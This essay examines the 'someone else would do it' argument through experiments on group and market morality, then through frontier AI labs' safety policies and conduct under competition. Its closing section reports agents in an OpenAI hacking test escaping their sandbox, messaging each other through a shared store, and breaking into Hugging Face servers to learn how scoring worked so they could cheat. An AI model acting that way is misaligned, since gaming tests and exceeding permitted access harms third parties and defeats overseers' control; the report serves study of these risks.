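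The researchers asked about these beliefs just after participants had chosen, so some might have adjusted their answers to excuse themselves. Falk and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, in which people could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. They also asked 87 observers, who had nothing to gain, to predict the choices, and the observers' estimates were much the same as the participants'.

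The charity experiment also found that people were more likely to choose selfishly in groups. Of 121 people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of 120 people in groups where one selfish choice cancelled everybody's donation. When the researchers gave participants the same choice again without warning, the share in groups rose by 12.5 percentage points, while the share among people deciding alone hardly changed. In another version, 240 people chose one after another, knowing what earlier members of their group had done. Once somebody had kept the money, about 95% of those who chose later in that group kept it too.

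People in the mouse groups may have cared about mice as much as those who decided alone, but thought that refusing would achieve less. Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021), in *Moral transgressions by groups*, point out that the two conditions offer different choices. A person alone trades one mouse for €10. In a group, refusing saves eight mice if everyone else refuses, and none otherwise. The expected harm is the same only for someone who thinks there is a one in eight chance that everyone else will refuse. About half of the people in the mouse groups put that chance at 10% or less, so by their own estimates, taking the money killed less than one mouse on average.

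### When one person is enough to do harm

The rule that one choice killed all the mice did far more damage than the change in people's behaviour. If people in groups had been exactly as willing to kill as people deciding alone, the chance of at least one killer among eight would still have been

1 − 0.54⁸ = 99.3%

and the extra willingness raised it only to 99.9%. Even without that extra willingness, there was an 89% chance that all 16 groups would lose their mice. If only one person in ten had been willing, a group of eight would still have killed its mice 57% of the time.

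On this small question, the participants resembled the staff of a mostly trustworthy lab, since 54% of those who decided alone refused to do the harm for money. Under the rule, whoever was least scrupulous made the decision. The same arithmetic applies to companies if any one of them can build a dangerous system. If each of five labs independently had an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 67%.

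Inside a company, a risky project usually needs several people's approval. If killing the mice had required all eight people to agree, and 46% of people were willing, the mice would have died only 0.2% of the time. But people may vote differently when the rule changes. Feess and colleagues had groups of three vote on whether to take $1.50 meant for Make-A-Wish, a charity for critically ill children, and share it among themselves. The more votes a group needed to take the money, the more often its members voted to take it. This was true even of people who knew their vote would decide the outcome, so they weren't just counting on others to decide it.

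One reason seems to be that people feel less guilty if others could also have prevented the harm. When the researchers replaced the other two votes with random ones, the number of votes required mattered less. People were also more willing to take the money if the other two members favoured taking it, even when those members' opinions no longer counted.

Requiring agreement can still prevent a lot of harm. Suppose it raised the share of people willing to take the money from 46% to a hypothetical 70%. A group of three that needed every vote would then take the money 34% of the time, compared with 84% if one vote were enough and the share stayed at 46%. But a lab that adds a fourth signature to its release form may get less extra care than it expects, because each signatory can rely on the other three.

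An earlier version of the mouse study suggests that some people like to leave part of the responsibility to chance. People deciding alone could choose the probability that their mouse would die, and a higher probability earned them more money. More than a third chose a probability between 0 and 100%, according to *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2016), an article by HCEO, a research network at the University of Chicago. Falk and Szech concluded that organisations should make individuals responsible for what happens. That should help when the outcome depends on one person, but its effect in the mouse study would have been limited, because 46% of people were willing to kill a mouse even when they were fully responsible.

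### When one person is enough to prevent it

Sometimes one good act is enough, as when an employee reports a danger that several colleagues have also seen. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, analyses such cases. Suppose reporting costs each witness c, and each would value the result at b, which is more than c. A single witness always reports. With n witnesses, each hopes that another will do it. They are equally happy to report or stay silent when the chance that all the others stay silent is c/b. If every witness is like this, the chance that nobody reports is

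(c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

If the result is worth ten times what a witness gives up by acting, the chance that nobody acts is 1% with two witnesses and nearly 8% with ten, and it never exceeds 10% however many there are. If the result is worth a thousand times as much, the chance never exceeds 0.1%, so the problem should be small when witnesses agree that they are facing a catastrophe.

The result changes if many people would never report anything. A single witness might be one of those people, while a larger group is more likely to include someone who will act. Campos-Mercade tested this with 378 people in Hamburg. Each could pay €3 to ensure that a stranger received €5, and one payment was enough no matter how many people could pay. He classed people as moral if they paid when nobody else could.

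In groups of three, 40% of these people paid when he told them that most of the others in their pool had also paid, and 60% paid when he told them that most had not. In both cases, about 85% paid when the decision was theirs alone. Overall, the stranger was worse off with a group than with one person only if at least about five-sixths of the people were moral. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* likewise reports that each person gave less often when others could give, but that the recipient was better off.

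Campos-Mercade also looked at 80 earlier studies of whether bystanders help someone in need. The person was more likely to get help from a group in 48 of them and from a single bystander in 32. Help from a single bystander tended to be more likely than help from a group where more than about 80% of people would help when alone. He warns that this comparison exaggerates the pattern, because he used the same figure to measure both how moral people were and how much worse the group did.

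He applies the result to whistleblowing. If few people at a company would risk retaliation, having more witnesses makes a report more likely, but if almost everyone would risk it, each may wait for somebody else to report. So staff at a lab may care about a problem even if nobody reports it. Unlike the people in Hamburg, who could not talk to one another, colleagues can agree on who will report a problem, or report it together.

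### Bargaining and repetition

Falk and Szech had published a better-known experiment in 2013, which seemed to show that markets erode moral values. A buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and if they agreed, a mouse died. Of the 36 sellers, 72.2% were willing to accept €10 or less, compared with 46.0% of people who decided alone. The 46.0% is 57 of 124 people, the same count as in the later mouse study, so the two studies appear to share a comparison group.

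However, the traders played ten rounds, while the people deciding alone chose only once. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) separated the effect of trading from the effect of repetition in an experiment with 666 people in Zurich. Participants who took the money cancelled a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough for basic surgery for a leprosy patient in India, instead of killing a mouse. The table gives the share willing to do this for 10 francs or less.

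| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding without bargaining | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Only repetition had a significant effect, and it was large; bargaining did not. Part of the repetition effect came from how the researchers measured willingness. Following Falk and Szech, they used the lowest price that each person accepted in any round, so ten rounds gave people ten chances to lapse. When they used each person's median price instead, the ten-round figures fell to about 57%, still well above the one-round figures.

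People did not become steadily more selfish over the ten rounds. Of the 98 who decided repeatedly without bargaining, 41 gave the same answer every time, and they were as strict as the people who chose only once. Among the other 57, whose answers varied, 89.5% would take 10 francs or less in their least strict round, but only 42.1% would in their strictest. Bartling and colleagues suggest that some people may treat a good choice in one round as permission for a worse one in another. If so, a company that decides about risk at every release has many opportunities to lapse. Its worst decision matters more than its typical one when the harm is irreversible.

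These bargaining experiments did not test the replacement argument. Both traders had to agree, so either could save the mouse or the donation by refusing, and nobody could take their place.

### Markets where others can take over

In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman compared three experimental markets that differed in how easily others could replace a trader who abstained. Each market had five buyers and five sellers, and every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In the first market, each person could trade one unit. In the second, each person could trade three units, but the market had room for three times as many trades, so replacing someone who abstained was still hard. In the third, every trader could supply or buy everything the market had room for, so if one abstained, another could make the same trade.

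In the first market, 16% of people tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing but cancelled a donation. In the second market 32% did, and in the third 83%. Total trade in the third market was statistically indistinguishable from what economists would expect of people who cared only about money. Repetition can't explain the differences, because people traded for the same number of rounds in every market.

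Ziegler and colleagues considered whether a few unscrupulous traders could have done all the business in the third market while everyone else abstained, but 83% is far more than a few. When they ran the market with people whose earlier choices put them near the middle of the moral range, and told them so, trade was just as selfish.

The other explanation is the replacement argument, and the evidence for it is better. People traded more when they thought others would replace them. To check that the belief influenced the behaviour and not the reverse, the researchers showed some participants selected information from earlier sessions. Participants led to expect more trading by others traded more themselves.

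Participants rated trading about equally inappropriate after all three markets, but in the third they traded anyway. Lab employees who say publicly that the race is dangerous and keep working in it are in a similar situation.

Ziegler and colleagues also asked traders to guess how moral the typical participant had been when deciding alone, before the market opened. Traders in the markets with several units per person were much too pessimistic. They had seen others trade and apparently concluded that those people cared little about the vaccines, when many were trading because they expected to be replaced. Labs could make the same mistake about each other. If two labs race because each expects the other to, each will see the other doing things that look reckless and feel surer that stopping would be pointless.

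### Social norms and ready-made excuses

A clear social norm may weaken the replacement argument. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) ran experiments in which another person could take a selfish opportunity if the participant passed it up. In a 2017 version of the paper, they reported that when a norm classed the selfish act as immoral, participants did not use the excuse that someone else would otherwise do it. Without such a norm, participants were more inclined to be selfish if someone else could otherwise take the opportunity. The published version says more cautiously that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

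This is hard to reconcile with the vaccine markets, where most people thought trading was wrong but traded anyway. One possible reason for the difference is that those traders acted repeatedly and could see others breaking the norm. People may follow a norm until they see someone else profit from ignoring it. If so, general agreement among AI researchers that an experiment is reckless would protect the public less once they had seen a rival run it.

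In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) tested the effect of suggesting the excuse to people. Their preliminary draft analyses the answers of 2,369 people from a sample representative of the German population. Participants chose between cheaper products and ones with lower carbon emissions, such as a flight from Munich to Paris for €85 and a train for €110. The purchases were hypothetical, but for a randomly selected fifth of participants, one choice had real consequences. For example, the researchers might pay someone the €25 difference if they had picked the flight, or make a donation to cut emissions if they had picked the train.

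Telling some participants that the flight would take place anyway, and that someone else might take it if they didn't, raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points. A similar replacement argument had a similar but statistically weaker effect for an ordinary cotton shirt, and no clear effect for apples from New Zealand. Telling another group that the seat might stay empty if they didn't fly raised the share choosing the flight by 12.1 points. Suggesting that the product would go to waste also had a larger effect than the replacement argument for the shirt and the apples.

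The two sentences give opposite accounts of what other people will do, yet both made people more selfish. Neither was relevant to the real money, because no other passenger could cancel a donation that resulted from a participant choosing the train. Some people may have answered as if they were really buying a ticket, but the result suggests that an excuse can make people more selfish without changing their estimate of the consequences. A lab that has spent heavily on training a model could use both excuses, saying that a rival may release something similar and that shelving the model would waste the money.

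### Differences between the experiments and AI labs

In the experiments with mice and vaccines, a replacement did the same harm as the person replaced. Participants could tell themselves that refusing was pointless, but not that someone worse would kill more mice. The results are therefore evidence about the no-difference version of the argument, whereas frontier labs mostly rely on the worse-hands version. Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, also used the worse-hands version in a 2016 speech quoted by Falk and colleagues. He defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that other Western countries would supply the weapons "with nothing like the same compunctions". People may find it even easier to go ahead if they believe they are more careful than whoever would replace them, but these experiments did not test that. Participants also could not make a rival more dangerous by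 competing with it, as a lab can.

The stakes were also tiny. At a lab, both the money and the possible harm are far larger, and the mouse study gives some reason to doubt that concern about the harm will outweigh the money. The researchers estimated that the average participant would have needed about €71 to make up for the death of eight mice, yet participants killed all eight for €10 per person. That estimate depends on assumptions about how people's values vary.

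Participants were mostly strangers who would never have to work together. In the mouse study, they collected their payments in sealed envelopes so that nobody would know what they had chosen. At a lab, colleagues and future employers may remember who approved a dangerous release, which could make people more careful. But they may also remember who tried to stop it, which could discourage people from objecting. An engineer who refuses may lose a career, which is much more than the €10 that participants gave up. Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for his part in hiding losses at the energy company Enron, said that if he had objected, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

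The people in the mouse groups could not talk or make a deal. Falk and colleagues estimate that only about 9% of them, an average of less than one person per group, would have killed eight mice for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. The other members could have paid anyone willing to kill €10 to refuse and still been better off by their own values. But they would have needed a way to find out who that was and to check that everyone kept the agreement.

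## How AI companies have written the argument into their safety policies

Frontier labs, unlike the people in the mouse groups, can make promises in advance. Many have published a safety policy, which ties the precautions the company will take to what its models can do. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI. Several of these policies also cover what the company may do if its rivals are less careful, so they put the replacement argument in writing.

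### The promise of 2023

The precautions in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally came in "AI Safety Levels", each stricter than the last. If a model developed a dangerous ability before the matching precautions were ready, Anthropic had to stop training and releasing such models until they were. The company defined the early levels in detail, including the third, which was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It left the fourth and higher levels largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) has since explained that it expected some of the later precautions to be difficult or impossible for a company to achieve alone. It had hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time it needed those precautions.

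As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. A footnote had always contained an exception, though most readers would take the quoted words as a promise to hold back whatever rivals did. Williams and Freund compared the exception's wording over time. In 2023 it covered an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version, of October 2024, it applied if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, which could happen in ordinary competition. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards while pressing the US government to regulate.

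Anthropic relaxed other rules too. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. In its public log of such changes, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had missed the old deadline by three days and argued that the short interval led to rushed tests. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for the third level so that it no longer covered theft of a model by sophisticated insiders, and it began applying the standard that same month. Anthropic's reason, given in the changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and they were more likely to do that by tricking the model past its safeguards than by stealing it. That may be a good reason, but the change shows that a company that writes its own rules can relax one just before it has to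 meet it.

### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026, and removed the promise to pause. Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem". It argued that the total risk from AI depends on every developer, so if one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said responsible developers would also lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

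This is the worse-hands version of the replacement argument. Anthropic may well be right that others would go ahead, but its passage doesn't mention that the company's own progress might make its rivals hurry.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that any developer be required to make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most capable states could not use the system, or a stolen copy, to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also have to show that its own staff, up to the chief executive, could not misuse it. Anthropic itself plans to run experimental security projects, keep central records of its important development work, have AI search those records for suspicious behaviour, and test its models' alignment systematically. Because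 these are mostly activities rather than results, Anthropic could carry out all of them and still not be safe enough by its own recommendation.

The policy also introduced two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic intends to meet but does not treat as binding. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, estimates the danger from the company's models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why the models' benefits justify that danger.

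If Anthropic concludes that AI like its own poses a high risk across the industry, and partly justifies going ahead by pointing to other developers, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in the Risk Report and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve it.

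These requirements are an improvement on a bare assertion that someone else would do it. They resemble the standard Judge Preston applied to the Rocky Hill coal mine, since Anthropic has to give evidence about particular competitors. However, it doesn't have to estimate how much its own models speed those competitors up. The policy defines the argument as a comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", which assumes that Anthropic can't affect those risks. If rivals respond to what Anthropic does, some of the risk they pose is avoidable.

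### Three situations involving competitors

An appendix to the policy contains conditional commitments, which are promises to hold back if a stated condition is met. They cover three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
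| Competitors have strong safeguards | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed |
| A competitor has a better precaution | The precaution is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying |

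If Anthropic leads, it has to wait only until it loses that lead. Suppose it is six months ahead and would need two years to show that the risk is contained. The policy would let it continue after about six months without having shown this. When Anthropic's promise depends on competitors having strong safeguards, all of them must have them, so one careless company is enough to release Anthropic. And in the situation most people have in mind when they talk about a race, where Anthropic is level with its rivals and at least one of them is careless, the appendix doesn't require it to delay at all.

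Since April 2026 the policy has made clear that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This wording shows outsiders that the company can still choose to pause, but gives them no way to hold it to a pause.

Anthropic itself judges whether a situation applies, and the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include interpreting the policy. The company admits that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its best judgment. Outside reviewers may criticise its reasoning afterwards. Because a duty to delay requires "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, uncertainty favours going ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defends this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that Anthropic can't easily find out what safeguards its competitors have or what their unreleased models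 can do. If it promised to pause whenever it lacked proof of their good conduct, it might have to make a large sacrifice that nobody thought wise. He describes the appendix as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and thinks it has little upside or downside.

Only a "highly capable" model can trigger a duty to delay. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic crosses this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and better methods together normally make training nine times as effective in a year, they would have to make it 81 times as effective in that time.

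In the July version, Anthropic also decided that progress doesn't count as doubling if it stays at its usual pace only because AI tools make up for a slowdown in everything else. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may just continue. So AI could be doing a large share of the research at Anthropic before any promise to delay applied.

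### Karnofsky's case

Karnofsky argues that these policies were never meant to make a careful company stop on its own. When he was developing the idea with METR in 2023, METR proposed that the policies let a company continue despite unacceptable risks if it had tried every other way of preventing them and other developers were creating such risks anyway. But the company would have to tell its employees, its board and governments that its own work was no longer safe.

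Karnofsky says the policies had other purposes: to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to help people agree about the risks. He accepts that Anthropic gave the impression that it had bound itself to pause, and is responsible for that impression.

He also thinks the old policy's later targets were too ambitious. The policy worked well when a target was difficult but achievable. To make its models harder to trick into helping with weapons, Anthropic needed help from many departments that had other priorities, and he believes it would not have managed this without something like the policy. The next targets were nowhere near achievable, so staff could either gamble on long shots or improve security gradually and hope the deadline didn't arrive. He compares this to running a race, where he gets a better time by aiming for a personal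 record than for a world record.

The comparison is persuasive about motivation, but nobody gets hurt if a runner is slow. Anthropic based the old targets on what it thought would keep the risk low, and they are still necessary for that even if the company can't reach them. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it kept similar standards as recommendations for the industry. RAND calls its own highest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible". Both Karnofsky and Anthropic cite this as a reason not to promise such security, but it could also be a reason not to build a model that needs it.

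Third, Karnofsky now expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that the risk is low nor persuade others that it is high, as happened with Anthropic's tests for biological weapons. METR's proposal had relied on a company knowing when its work had become dangerous and being able to convince others. Karnofsky thinks that if a company stopped on its own in the grey zone, people would mostly see it as raising a false alarm, and its competitors would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also mentions that the threat of a pause put pressure on the people assessing risk.

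Finally, Karnofsky doubts that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would be glad if all of them held back. He believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If so, pausing would put Anthropic at a great disadvantage and achieve little. But Karnofsky chose not to name these companies, so outsiders can't check the claim. And if Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind meant it when he said he would support a pause that all his competitors joined, the claim can't be true of every rival.

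Karnofsky does not rule out a unilateral pause. He has written a private document about when he would favour one, and one of his critics asked him to publish it. If Anthropic adopted and published such a list of circumstances, even without promising to follow it, outsiders would at least know when to ask why the company had not paused.

### The critics' case

A promise to pause is easy to keep while models are harmless. It matters only once safeguards fall short and stopping would be expensive, which is also when a company most wants to be free of it. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. When they dropped the promise, it had not yet required a pause, but they could see that it might.

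A commenter on Karnofsky's essay made this objection by imagining a website that promises never to share its users' private messages. The website then changes its privacy policy, shares the messages, and tells an angry user that the promise only described the policy at the time. Karnofsky responds to such complaints that the revision took a year of effort, so Anthropic could not simply change its mind whenever it liked. That answers the charge that the change was casual, but a promise that a company can abandon after a year's work is still much weaker than it sounded.

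Outsiders had also relied on the promise. The same reader reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Many of these conversations began with a complaint that Anthropic had broken an earlier assurance not to push AI capabilities forward. Employees disputed that any such assurance existed and said people should hold the company to the explicit commitment in the policy instead.

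The reader quoted an old exchange with Evan Hubinger, the alignment researcher who later supported Coxon. Hubinger replied that he had only been disputing the claim that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. He thought it had been very clear, and said the company had since changed it. He added that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by becoming regulation, which now seemed extremely unlikely. Hubinger is probably right about what the text said. But the people asking wanted to know what Anthropic would do, and a clear policy is poor evidence of that if Anthropic can rewrite it.

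According to the reader, this reliance did practical harm. Some people who wanted the United States to stay ahead of China dismissed the danger that China would steal the best models, because Anthropic had committed to preventing such theft. Many people concerned about AI safety went to work on measuring dangerous abilities, expecting companies or governments to act once the measurements passed a threshold. The reader thinks they would have done better to campaign for immediate limits. This is one person's account of other people's decisions, and the measurements are useful for other purposes. The reader had long thought the security targets unachievable, and so agrees with Karnofsky that they were a mistake, but objects that Anthropic let people believe in them for so long.

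Critics also fear that other companies will follow. Many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and if the company best known for caution calls a promise to pause unrealistic, the others can too. Karnofsky replies that he doesn't believe any frontier lab would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this, so little is lost by admitting it. He thinks abandoning the promise at the last possible moment would have sent a worse signal. After he wrote this, OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, but only for about two weeks.

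Karnofsky and Anthropic, his employer, give somewhat different reasons for the change. He writes that the main aim was to correct design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation were already known. Anthropic's announcement lists an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one of three reasons, alongside ambiguous evidence and requirements that one company can hardly meet alone. Karnofsky considers both accounts honest and thinks people had understood the original policy differently. If politics was the obstacle, Anthropic should be willing to restore the promise when politics changes, but on Karnofsky's account a unilateral promise was a bad idea from the start.

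### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. As they see it, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, though it believed it would then lose its ability to do safety research. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also note that the company did not weaken any precaution already in use, and that no other frontier lab gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

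They point out that the new policy reversed the default. Under the old rules, Anthropic began with strict requirements for future models and could relax them if competitors were lax. It now begins with weaker requirements and adopts stricter ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic knew exactly what its competitors were doing, it might end up with the same safeguards either way. Without that knowledge, the default often decides the outcome, because Anthropic now needs evidence before it has to strengthen its safeguards, whereas it used to need evidence to relax them.

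Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone. For example, it could have committed a minimum number of staff or amount of money to its safety goals, or required the board to approve any model above a certain level of ability. They add that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic seemed to be. This is a reasonable test of anyone who uses the replacement argument, because a company that would stop if its rivals did has good reason to want a law that stops them all.

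They were also concerned that Anthropic largely evaluates its own work. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. A later revision partly addressed this concern. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of any Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval.

The July revision reduced scrutiny from inside the company. Anthropic had promised to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, but now it has to show them to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal omissions. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to share with everyone as the company grows. That is understandable, but employees can't object to a risk if the omissions keep them from learning about it.

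### Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical. A model with a High ability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with a Critical ability also needs them during development. If another developer releases such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the release has happened and conclude that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and can reject the advice of the company's internal safety group.

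Like Anthropic's old footnote, this clause treats a careless rival as grounds for an exception, so OpenAI has to justify using it. The public acknowledgement makes the clause harder to use quietly. The requirement to have better safeguards than the rival is weaker than it looks, because if the rival has none, almost any safeguards would meet it. And a company can nearly always argue that its contribution to the overall risk is too small to matter. If ten companies each added half a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, each might call its share negligible, like Glover's bandits with their beans.

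OpenAI is now replacing this framework. In May 2026 it still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, in a separate document on how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). On August 18 it announced a rewrite. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's explanation that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI was also responding to the July break-in at Hugging Face and to signs that Astra, a model then in preparation, was close to the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model behind the break-in because it had underestimated that model's abilities.

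Both dangers came from OpenAI's own models, so a clause about careless rivals did not help with either. The company made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, regardless of what rivals did, although this required roughly 20% more computing power. A frontier lab can evidently accept a large expense without waiting for others to do the same, at least after a public embarrassment.

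The old framework remained in use while OpenAI worked on the new one. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical for hacking, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a lab continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI described this as an aspiration and was still working on a framework to put it into practice. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe, not that it is safer than a competitor's. If OpenAI makes safety cases binding, it will have to decide whether a rival's progress can ever justify continuing without one.

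Google DeepMind took a similar position a year before Anthropic did. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework presented the company's precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did too. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind did not have to identify a careless rival before holding back on its precautions.

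Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published the same month, built the comparison into its definition of the highest level of risk. A model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophes on Meta's list, so a model would not qualify if people could already get the same help elsewhere. This is a sensible way to measure how much difference one model makes, but it means that nobody at the company has to argue that someone else would do it anyway. Once two companies had released equally dangerous models, each could use this test to clear its own model by pointing to the other's.

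## What companies have done under competitive pressure

Several labs have reserved the right, in writing, to take less care if their rivals do. Most mathematical models of races predict that a lab will cut precautions when rivals are close, and many of the labs' decisions since 2024 fit that prediction. But a lab can also drop a test because it was useless, or miss a danger because nobody thought of it. Unless someone who took part in the decision gave competition as a reason, outsiders are only inferring that it was the cause, usually from the timing.

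### Shorter tests and late safety reports

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that safety staff had squeezed their tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The employees described pressure to meet a date, but we can only infer from the timing that OpenAI chose that date because of Google.

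In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the story, says the newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the work, who also described fewer resources and less thorough tests. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

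The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the change. GPT-4 was a new generation of model, whereas many later releases were updates, and software can now run tests that people once ran by hand. But greater efficiency doesn't explain why the testers found the work less thorough. City AM presents the cuts as part of OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI. Competition is probably a cause, but this isn't documented, because the explanation comes from journalists and anonymous staff rather than the managers who set the schedule.

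Labs have also released models before telling the public how they tested them. In February 2025, OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, about three weeks before publishing its safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and took about three weeks to publish a model card, a short document on a model's tests and limits. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later. People could use these models for weeks before they could check the evidence that they were safe.

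Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and considered the first release experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company was launching models more often to keep up with the industry. Her statement supports competition as a reason for the faster launches, but not for the missing model card. At xAI, the role of competition is only an inference. The company was trying to catch up with older labs, but it may have neglected its paperwork for reasons other than haste.

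The clearest statement of a competitive motive comes from Meta and concerns more ordinary harms. In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had pushed staff to loosen the limits on its companion chatbots to make them more engaging. Employees recalled him saying that he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this. If their memory is accurate, he gave competition as his reason. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards.

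### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was meant to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents could install software from a shared store, and they discovered they could also use it to leave one another messages. On July 8, some of them exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and disclosed the break-in two days later.

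Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and started looking for a way to cheat.

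Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate answers the test would accept. But they expected the scoring program to read their records and reject any answer they had obtained in an unintended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built the check they were trying to evade, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway.

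### Whether haste played a part

METR's investigation can't show whether OpenAI had been hurrying, because OpenAI limited it to events between June 26 and July 13, and it didn't cover the company's own response. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, although METR wrote that it had marked every removal that mattered to its conclusions. Most of the evidence about OpenAI's decisions therefore comes from OpenAI.

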